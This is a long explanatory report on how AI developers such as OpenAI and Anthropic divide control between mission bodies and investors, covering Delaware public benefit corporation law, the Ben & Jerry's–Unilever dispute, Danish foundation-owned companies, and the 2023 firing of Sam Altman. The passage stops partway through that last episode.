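# Divided mandates on AI company boards: public benefit corporations, mission trusts, nonprofit control and investor rights

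## How boards, shareholders and public-benefit duties work

A divided mandate is a governance arrangement in which the people who direct a company, or the people who choose them, must serve both a public mission and investors' returns. Two leading AI developers have one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints and can remove every director of its for-profit company. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gives a trust the power to elect most of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Both companies have raised many billions of dollars from investors who expect a profit. Whether a board in that position can keep a costly safety commitment depends partly on its members and partly on ordinary company law, which governs who chooses directors, what directors owe and to whom, and who can sue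 them. Most of that law is Delaware's, because most large American companies, including these two, are incorporated there.

### The board and the people who choose it

The board of directors has final authority over a corporation's business, though it rarely runs anything day to day. As Anthropic explains in a 2023 post about its trust, the board usually selects and oversees the leadership team, above all the chief executive, and that team hires and manages everyone else. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting can decide a matter, unless the company's charter (its founding document, filed with the state) or its bylaws require more. On a five-member board, whoever chooses three directors can expect to win a contested vote, as long as the three agree. The board may also delegate most of its powers to a committee,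 even one with a single member. A safety committee could therefore hold the full board's authority over product releases, although it could not change the bylaws or approve a step that the law reserves for a stockholder vote.

Stockholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any of them, with or without cause. If the board is staggered, so that only some seats come up for election each year, stockholders need cause unless the charter says otherwise. Directors cannot remove one another. Delaware's Court of Chancery restated that rule in 2010 in *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, which Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* summarizes. A board can dismiss its chief executive, but if that person is also a director, the stockholders decide whether to remove them from the board. Nonprofit corporations have more freedom, since a corporation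 without stock may set different rules in its charter.

A share normally combines a claim on money (dividends, or part of the price if someone buys the company) with a vote. A charter can separate the two by creating classes of shares with different rights. It can also give one class the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Mission bodies often get their power from this provision. They are nonprofits, trusts or independent boards that can override or replace investors' choices for the sake of a mission.

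Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its stock market listing, shows how far voting power can be separated from economic rights. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class N shares, mostly held by strategic business partners, carry none, but both have the same economic rights. The trust's Class T shares elect a majority of the board but have no economic rights. The company's co-founders hold a single Class F share, also without economic rights, that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally.

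### What directors and trustees owe

A person who manages something for others has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care means gathering the relevant facts and thinking before deciding. Loyalty means putting the interests in one's charge ahead of one's own.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and stockholders enforce them through elections and lawsuits. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. So an ordinary board can usually spend money on safety, particularly if it can explain the spending as good for the company in the long run. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, reports that some scholars therefore regard the public benefit corporation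 (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, as close to redundant.

The difference is easiest to see when somebody offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Gadinis argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to own a public forum, rejecting his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a PBC could have weighed such concerns against the price, because the law requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit.

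A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe duties of care and loyalty to its charitable purposes, so they have no duty to maximize investors' returns. Typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce these duties, and Delaware does not let donors sue. If the directors agree among themselves, enforcement depends on the attorney general, who has many other charities to oversee.

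In an ordinary trust, a person called the settlor gives property to a trustee to manage for the benefit of named people. These beneficiaries can sue a trustee who fails in that duty. A purpose trust has a declared purpose instead of beneficiaries, and Delaware permits one for any purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", charitable or otherwise. Without beneficiaries, someone else has to act if the trustees neglect the purpose. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, approved in August 2025 and applicable to trusts of any date, calls this person an "enforcer". The trust document can appoint an enforcer, and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if nobody suitable is willing and able to serve. The enforcer is also a fiduciary unless the document provides otherwise. Someone with a particular interest in the purpose can ask the court to appoint or remove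 an enforcer, but an interest shared with the public at large is not enough. The document may also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was set up for the good of humanity, but the public cannot sue to enforce it. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped to draft the arrangement, the trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. *Amoral Drift* finds this odd, because stockholders might well sue trustees who harm the company but have little reason to sue lax trustees who let an unsafe and profitable strategy go ahead. The company's right to sue does not fully answer the objection, because the directors who would normally decide whether to use it are the people the trustees are there to check.

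### The public benefit corporation statute, step by step

Delaware introduced the PBC on August 1, 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, 2020). The rules are in eight short sections of the state's corporation law (361 to 368), and ordinary corporate law applies to anything they don't cover.

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines the form as a for-profit corporation that intends to produce a public benefit and to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". The charter must name at least one specific benefit. Almost anything qualifies: a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on any category of people, communities or interests other than stockholders as such, whether the effect is artistic, medical, religious or technological. Anthropic's chosen benefit is the responsible development and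 maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Two directors could both believe in that purpose and disagree completely about whether to release a given model. (Sections 363 and 364 are housekeeping: a nonprofit without stock may not merge with a PBC, and stock certificates must disclose PBC status.)

Section 365 contains the central duty. Directors must manage the company in a way that balances

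- the stockholders' financial interests,
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and
- the specific public benefit in the charter.

The section does not weight or rank the interests that directors must balance. It also limits the duty in several ways. Directors owe no duty to the affected people or to the public benefit's intended recipients merely because the company is a PBC. They satisfy their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if the decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself make a director conflicted. Unless the charter provides otherwise, an unconflicted director who fails to balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of the rules on liability and indemnification. Delaware companies can use their charters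 to shield directors from personal damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty, so a charter clause of this kind in effect also protects unconflicted directors who fail to balance.

Section 366 requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must set out the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board therefore assesses the company against standards the board itself chose. The company doesn't have to make the report public, but its charter or bylaws can require publication, annual reports, or certification by an outside party.

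Under section 367, stockholders may sue to enforce the balance only if they own, individually or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. In a private PBC worth $100 billion with one class of stock, plaintiffs would need about $2 billion of shares. After a listing at the same value, they would need only $2 million, or 0.002% of the company. A listing thus lets much smaller holders sue, though the protections in section 365 still apply. A mission body that holds only a few special voting shares might not meet the minimum by itself, and would then have to rely on its power over board seats.

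Delaware law no longer requires a special vote to give up PBC status. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) included a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, and leaving the form required the approval of two-thirds of the stock. The legislature had removed that requirement by the time of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). Under the ordinary rules for amending a charter, which now apply, the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it, with a separate class vote if the change would adversely alter the special rights of a class. A charter can require a larger majority. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists the latest changes to the wider corporation law, none of which affects the PBC sections. Unless its charter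 adds protections, a company therefore keeps its PBC status as long as either the board or the holders of a majority of the votes support it.

### A profitable model with a disputed risk

Suppose a PBC has a new model ready, and management expects it to earn $1 billion in its first three months. Some of the company's safety researchers believe the model could help a moderately skilled attacker shut down a power grid. Others think the tests exaggerate the danger. The board can release the model now or spend three months on further testing.

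If the PBC's directors study the evidence and vote to wait, a stockholder who sues has almost no case. An ordinary board could probably wait too, by reasoning that a disaster would cost the company more than the lost sales. But the PBC's directors may wait even if they expect stockholders to end up poorer, as long as they have considered stockholders' interests along with the other interests at stake.

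If the same directors vote to release after the same study, people who live on that power grid cannot sue them for failing to balance competing interests. A stockholder with a large enough holding can, but would have to show that the directors did not inform themselves, had a conflict, or made a decision that no sensible person would approve. The last is almost impossible to show when there are qualified researchers on both sides. Owning shares that might jump in value on release day does not by itself count as a conflict. The Delaware Code also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from carefully chosen experts or from the company's officers, such as a reassuring memo from management.

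The duty might compel a delay in an extreme case, such as if the board refused to look at the test results, the decisive vote came from a director with a side deal that depended on the launch, or the evidence of catastrophe was so plain that approval was irrational. Even then, shareholders with enough stock would have to be willing to sue. *Amoral Drift* notes that there has been very little public litigation against directors over a company's purpose, so nobody knows exactly where a court would draw these lines for a frontier AI model.

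### Investor rights and less formal pressure

Investors seldom rely on fiduciary duty alone. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies hoping that one or two will pay for the rest, usually take preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock when a company is sold or dissolved. They often want a board seat too. When Anthropic created its trust, it also created a board seat for investors in its Series C and later funding rounds to fill. Other common terms include vetoes over a sale or a new issue of shares, access to financial information, a non-voting observer at board meetings, and a right to repayment if a specified condition is not met.

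Some investor rights are set out in contracts outside the charter. The Delaware Code lets a company make contracts with current or prospective stockholders, despite the general rule that the board manages its business. Such a contract can commit the company to seek an investor's consent before taking specified steps. An investor that is also a supplier or customer may hold further power through a license or a cloud-computing agreement. An override clause can allow a large majority of shareholders to change or end the mission body's powers. Morley and colleagues describe one in Anthropic's arrangement as a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees.

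*Amoral Drift* argues that in a private AI company these formal rights may be the smaller worry. Its title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who proposed that public companies tend to shed their social commitments under the threat of takeover. A bidder offers a high price because it plans to drop the commitment and raise profits. Each small stockholder knows that their own shares will not decide the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell. Managers who foresee such a bid drop the commitment before it comes. A private AI company does not have many small stockholders, but *Amoral Drift* points to another group, "superstakeholders", who are employees and suppliers that own a large interest in future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without.

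Employees who hold stock gain if a risky bet succeeds, so they have less reason to prefer a cautious, stable employer than those paid only a salary. The value of that stock can change quickly. In February 2024, OpenAI's employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Skilled AI developers can also find another job within days, which makes a threat to leave together believable, and a board has no legal power to stop them.

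Suppliers of computing power have a similar hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that the company's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. Obligations of that size put pressure on a board even when the supplier makes no demands, because the bills are due whether or not a model is on sale.

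Investors can also influence a company through its next funding round. Banks are reluctant to lend to young companies with uncertain prospects, so a startup that spends more than it earns must keep persuading investors to buy new shares. An investor who dislikes a safety policy can decline to buy, even without the power to veto the policy. This pressure is weaker when the company has more cash. By Mowshowitz's count, in October 2026 Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. That is a large reserve, but it looks less comfortable when compared with the company's computing commitments.

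In its 2023 post, Anthropic reasoned that workers, customers and suppliers could protect their own interests by negotiating, but that the general public needed someone to represent it because it signs no contracts with an AI developer. *Amoral Drift* treats this bargaining power as the main threat to the mission. The chapter probably overstates its case when it calls the danger from traditional shareholders "virtually nonexistent", because an investor who can withhold the next funding round has much the same leverage as an engineer who can walk out. But it is right that special share classes and trusts do nothing to stop investors from withholding money or engineers from leaving.

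### Splits within a director's duties and splits between bodies

In a plain PBC, each director is supposed to weigh both profit and mission, and outsiders see only the result. Stockholders alone elect and remove directors. If most stockholders want returns, directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to favor returns, even if the law gives them latitude to do otherwise. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for adding a trust, saying that PBC status allowed its directors to consider the public but did not make them accountable to anyone on the public's behalf.

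The alternative is to divide the mandate between bodies, so that a nonprofit or a trust holds certain powers for the mission while investors hold others for themselves. This makes a conflict harder to settle quietly, because the mission body must either use its power, by replacing a director or refusing consent, or let the matter pass. It may know much less about the business than the managers it oversees, and may depend on them for most of its information.

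OpenAI and Anthropic use both methods, with a mission body above a PBC board. A director elected by a mission body still owes the company the three-way balance and cannot simply follow the mission body's orders, so that body's influence comes from choosing the director and being able to choose someone else. Directors of a nonprofit parent owe their duty to the charity's purpose, whereas Anthropic describes its trustees as having to ensure that the company responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of those it affects, so the trustees also have a divided mandate.

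## Earlier companies under a mission body: Ben and Jerry's and the Danish foundations

Other companies divided control between investors and a mission body well before OpenAI and Anthropic did. The Vermont ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's adopted such an arrangement in 2000, when the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. The arrangement lasted two decades before breaking down in public. In Denmark, foundations have controlled some of the country's largest companies for generations, mostly without similar fights.

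### The sale to Unilever and the independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes as well as to make money. The share price halved between 1993 and 1999, which attracted buyers. As van den Hoek recounts in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (2025), Cohen joined a group of investors who offered $38 a share to take the company private, but Unilever won with an offer of $43.60 a share, or about $326 million in total. The board had insisted that any buyer acknowledge the company's social mission and accept an independent board to look after it.

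The merger agreement made Unilever the sole shareholder and gave it control of finances and operations. Unilever could also choose the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board in good faith. Unilever filled two of the new board's eleven seats, and the nine independent directors chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, note that an independent director could be removed only at the request of a majority of the independent directors.

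This board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority of directors reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand. But many licensing decisions are also operational, and the agreement gave no guidance on settling conflicts between the two sides.

For twenty years, Unilever and the board kept their disputes private. According to the board's later court filings, in 2008 Unilever dropped a plan to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, after the directors objected that the closure would violate the social mission. If that is right, the board could sometimes prevail even when it cost Unilever money.

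### The Israeli licence

Since the late 1980s a company run by Avi Zinger had made Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence in Israel and sold it there and in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to sales in the settlements. This was difficult to do through Zinger, because Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers based on where they live.

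On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales of its ice cream in the occupied territories and would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a promise that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The independent directors had not approved that promise and publicly accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement.

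More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and several ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever shares. Zinger and some of Unilever's shareholders sued, although a court later dismissed the shareholders' case. Senators and the Israeli government also pressured Unilever.

### What the dispute cost Unilever

The largest estimates of Unilever's losses are the least reliable. Fried and Reiter report that its stock market value fell by almost $10 billion in a very short period. But in the same week Unilever published disappointing results and warned that rising commodity prices would reduce its profit margin. After that warning, the share price fell by as much as 6%, which is about $9 billion for a company then worth about $150 billion. The dispute therefore probably caused little of the loss.

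*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives higher figures. It reports that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, and that its market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion. Those six months extended into January 2022, when investors also reacted badly to Unilever's failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. Neither account compares the share price with the level expected from the wider market and Unilever's results, so neither shows how much of the fall the dispute caused.

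The pension funds' sales are much easier to attribute to the dispute. New York's state fund held $111 million of Unilever shares, and Gioino puts the states' total sales at almost $1 billion. Unilever did not lose that amount, since other investors bought the shares. The total was less than 1% of the company's value.

Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022. The dispute may have contributed, because the activist investor Nelson Peltz had urged Jope to end the boycott and had then joined Unilever's board. Jope had also been criticized for weak performance and the GSK bid. Apart from legal fees, the clearest direct costs came from a December 2022 settlement with the independent directors. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and, after a later amendment, $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy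 Palestinian almonds or otherwise help the farmers who grow them. These promises total at least $25 million, a tiny amount for a company of Unilever's size.

### How Unilever and its successor overrode the board

In June 2022, before Zinger's licence expired, Unilever settled his lawsuit by transferring to him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the occupied territories, including the Hebrew version of the trademark. This made him the permanent owner of the local business. The independent directors sued Unilever in July, but the sale had already closed. Although they had a contractual say over the brand, Unilever controlled the assets and could act before they did.

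The conflict continued after the December settlement. In March 2024 an arbitrator ruled that Unilever had reasonably rejected the two organizations that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, had chosen for the first year's donations. The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked the agreed donations and suppressed statements about the war in Gaza.

Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, left in March 2025. The independent directors say Unilever removed him for supporting the company's activism. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). In June Unilever cut off roughly $5 million a year in funding for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, saying its trustees had resisted an audit. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned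 in protest in September.

Unilever had already announced in March 2024 that it would spin off its ice cream brands, and The Magnum Ice Cream Company began trading as a separate business in December 2025. Unilever described the move as an attempt to win back shareholders' confidence. Fried and Reiter suggest that Unilever may have wanted to protect itself from further trouble with the independent directors. That is plausible, but Unilever spun off its whole ice cream business, including Magnum, which has higher sales than Ben & Jerry's.

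Around the time of the spin-off, Magnum bypassed the protection against removal. It changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. It also required directors to sign a new code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board.

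The directors challenged these changes in court, but in August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. Castel found that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors, though they can still challenge the new eligibility rules. The ruling shows how much a mission body's powers depend on who can sue to enforce them.

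Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports Cohen's view that the company appointed the directors improperly. A company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. In September Magnum filed counterclaims alleging that Mittal breached fiduciary duties and channeled around $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit Mittal had founded (*Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, Claims Journal, 2026). Mittal's lawyer called the filing a pressure tactic. In December Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026).

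### Fried and Reiter's argument

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, draw a general warning from this case about "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social mission. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

The argument starts with founders who want their company to benefit society but do not trust directors appointed by investors to put society first. They therefore give power to guardians whom investors cannot replace. But there is no agreed measure of benefit to society, so the company cannot reward guardians for producing it as it rewards managers for profit. Guardians therefore have no financial reason to pursue the mission well, and they do not risk dismissal if they pursue it badly.

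The usual criticism, which *Amoral Drift* shares, is that guardians in this position will do too little because financial pressure wears them down. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much, taking drastic action that hurts both investors and the mission. They call this outcome "double trouble". They don't count harm to investors alone as a failure, since guardians exist partly to give up profit for the mission.

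Fried and Reiter identify only three companies that have had guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. In their view, the first two ended in double trouble. They include OpenAI because its nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and soon had to take him back. They suggest that Anthropic may have avoided double trouble because stockholders can use its override clause to remove the guardians. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove.

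The count of three depends on a narrow definition. Fried and Reiter leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which are controlled by mission bodies but have no outside investors seeking a return. They also leave out companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, because the bodies that control them need the business to make money. They count only companies whose missions were understood from the start to conflict sharply with investors' interests. Studying those companies separately is reasonable, but the definition excludes many of the cases in which a mission body and investors have got along.

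Ben & Jerry's does not fit that definition very well. When Unilever bought it, the head of Unilever's North American food business attributed much of the brand's success to its connection with "basic human values". Unilever may have expected the social mission to help sell ice cream. Any conflict was manageable for twenty years, until a sharp one arose over an issue the merger agreement did not mention.

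Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their mandate, because the company's historical mission was supposed to be nonpartisan and concerned matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk. However, the mission statement that van den Hoek quotes also includes eliminating injustice in "international communities" and supporting nonviolent ways to achieve peace, which the directors could plausibly read as covering the West Bank. This weakens the charge that they ignored their mandate but supports the broader worry that guardians can take an open-ended mission in directions nobody foresaw.

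The claim that the directors defeated their own mission is stronger. They wanted to end sales in the West Bank, and Zinger ended up with a permanent right to sell there. But Unilever transferred that right over their objections, so the episode can also be read as showing that the directors had too little power to protect the mission. They could announce a decision but could not enforce it, because Unilever ran operations and held the assets. Giving them more power might have produced the result they wanted, at a higher cost to Unilever.

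The bylaw changes of December 2025 also cast doubt on the idea that nobody could remove these directors. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the changes is in dispute and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. Van den Hoek, writing before the changes, had called the independent board's control of its own seats "surprisingly resilient" compared with contractual promises. That control outlasted most such promises, but it failed when a new owner rewrote the rules on who could serve.

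### Companies that foundations control

Danish enterprise foundations are the main alternative model. Each has no owners or members, controls one or more businesses, and spends its income from them on the purposes in its charter. The Carlsberg Foundation, which the brewer J. C. Jacobsen established in 1876 to support science, holds a minority of Carlsberg's shares but a majority of the votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the drug company that makes Ozempic.

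The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter requires it to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research. It must also support medical research, diabetes care in Danish research hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Fried and Reiter argue that these commercial and charitable aims rarely conflict with investors' interests, because a foundation that votes for a stable and profitable company also gets more money for its grants.

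The same reasoning applies to Hershey, the American chocolate company, which a charitable trust controls for the benefit of a school. Fried and Reiter follow the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg in distinguishing businesses that a nonprofit controls to earn income from those it controls to make sure they serve a social purpose. Hershey belongs to the first group and OpenAI to the second.

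### Evidence on performance and survival

Research on Danish companies has mostly found that those owned by foundations do about as well as others. There are good reasons to expect them to do worse, because a hostile bidder cannot take them over and the people who control them do not personally receive the profits. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, by Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004), compared foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange with other listed companies and found that they did no worse on accounting profits, returns to shareholders or market value.

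Thomsen and three colleagues again used Danish data in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). They found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. They may survive longer partly because a foundation that holds most of the votes can refuse every takeover. Founders may also be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already sound. These studies therefore do not prove that giving an ordinary company to a foundation would make it last longer.

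In a 2013 working paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. They measured how separate each foundation was from its company's managers and found that companies performed better where the separation was greater. Their explanation is that a foundation board at some distance from the business judges it more as an outside owner would.

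The American evidence is less favorable. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff studied the Hershey trust's 2002 plan to sell its controlling stake. Hershey's shares rose more than 25% relative to what market movements predicted when the plan became public. They fell nearly 12% on the same measure after Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained an injunction and the trustees abandoned the sale. Investors evidently thought Hershey would be worth more without the trust in control, although some of the rise may have reflected the premium a buyer would pay for any controlling stake.

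All these studies measure financial performance, stability or survival. They give some reassurance that a self-governing foundation need not ruin a company, but little evidence on whether a foundation would make its company give up a profitable product to protect the public.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces the board

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation intervened forcefully in the company it controls. Novo Nordisk was losing market share in weight-loss drugs to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. In May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave.

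In October the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors announced that they would step down as well. They had proposed adding some new expertise to the board while keeping most of its members, but the foundation wanted more extensive change. On November 14 shareholders elected a new board chaired by Lars Rebien Sørensen, who also chaired the foundation and had once been Novo Nordisk's chief executive.

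A mission body with enough votes can thus replace a company's independent directors within weeks. Here it did so because it thought the company was responding too slowly to competition, so most investors shared its interest in better results, even if they disagreed about the remedy. Choosing Sørensen to lead both boards does carry a risk, because it reduces the separation that Hansmann and Thomsen associated with better performance.

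### The difference an economic stake makes

Unilever held all the shares in Ben & Jerry's, so it bore the financial loss when the independent directors made a bad decision. The Novo Nordisk Foundation bears about 28% of any fall in the value of Novo Nordisk's shares, and a long decline would leave it with less money for research grants. This gives the foundation a reason to avoid reckless decisions that the Ben & Jerry's directors lacked, but also a reason to tolerate a profitable product that harms people outside the company.

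Like the Ben & Jerry's board, Anthropic's trust has no economic stake. The OpenAI Foundation does have a stake in OpenAI's for-profit company, which Fried and Reiter put at 26%, close to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's share of Novo Nordisk. But the OpenAI Foundation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and while it can spend profits on that purpose, it may also have to forgo profits to serve it.

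## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the firing of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. They had the legal authority, and no investor had a vote. But within five days Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who fired him had agreed to leave. More is public about this episode than about most boardroom disputes because Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit went to trial in 2026, and many of the people involved testified under oath.

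### The structure in 2023

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors chose their own successors. Musk, who provided most of the early money, left the board in February 2018.

Donations could not pay for the computing power that the most capable systems required. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, which it called a "capped-profit" company, that could take money from investors and give equity to staff (OpenAI, 2019). Each investor could receive up to an agreed multiple of their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round, and OpenAI expected to set lower ones in later rounds.

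If an investor put $10 million into the first round and the stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion, the most the cap allowed, and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. If the stake earned $900 million, the investor would keep all of it. The cap therefore did little to dampen the ordinary pursuit of profit, since it mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, which its founders thought possible.

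Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed up to $13 billion by 2023. In a January 2023 memo described in GeekWire's trial coverage, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on that $13 billion, about seven times the investment. A footnote added 20% a year from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years.

None of this money bought a vote on the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit wholly owned a management company that controlled the for-profit business, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains. Fried and Reiter put Microsoft's share of the operating company at 49%, with the rest in a holding company for the nonprofit, employees and other investors. But that share was an economic interest, and Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The board could end Microsoft's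 licenses to OpenAI's technology by declaring that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

OpenAI also tried to keep directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

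OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything and that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. The company's duty to its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI wrote this duty into the company's operating agreement, as Not For Private Gain, a campaign against weakening the nonprofit's control, later pointed out.

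The board had eight members in 2019 and six by November 2023. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The three outsiders lacked a majority, so they could not fire Altman without Sutskever. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several directors had left and most of the remaining board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

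### November 16 to 21, 2023

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

The board told Altman of his firing in a video call at noon on Friday. In its public announcement, OpenAI (2023) said a board review had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's ability to do its job. The directors gave no example. They also removed Brockman from the board, expecting him to stay at the company, but he resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports that three more people had left by the evening, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft had learned of the firing only minutes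 before the public did. It reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI in a public statement and privately pressed for Altman's return.

On Saturday other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, joined that effort. SemiAnalysis reported that most employees, including Murati, publicly backed Altman and Brockman that night. Microsoft was already preparing an alternative, and court filings summarized in Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* show that its lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new AI subsidiary within a day of the firing. Meanwhile, OpenAI's remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

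The directors also met OpenAI's executives. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director, whom Sutskever later identified as Toner, answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible account of the directors' legal position, because they owed their duty to the nonprofit's purpose and the investors had signed documents acknowledging this. Many people still found the remark outrageous.

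Negotiations over Altman's return failed on Sunday. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that firing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Murati, who had been texting with Altman for hours, told him things were going "very bad". That night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team.

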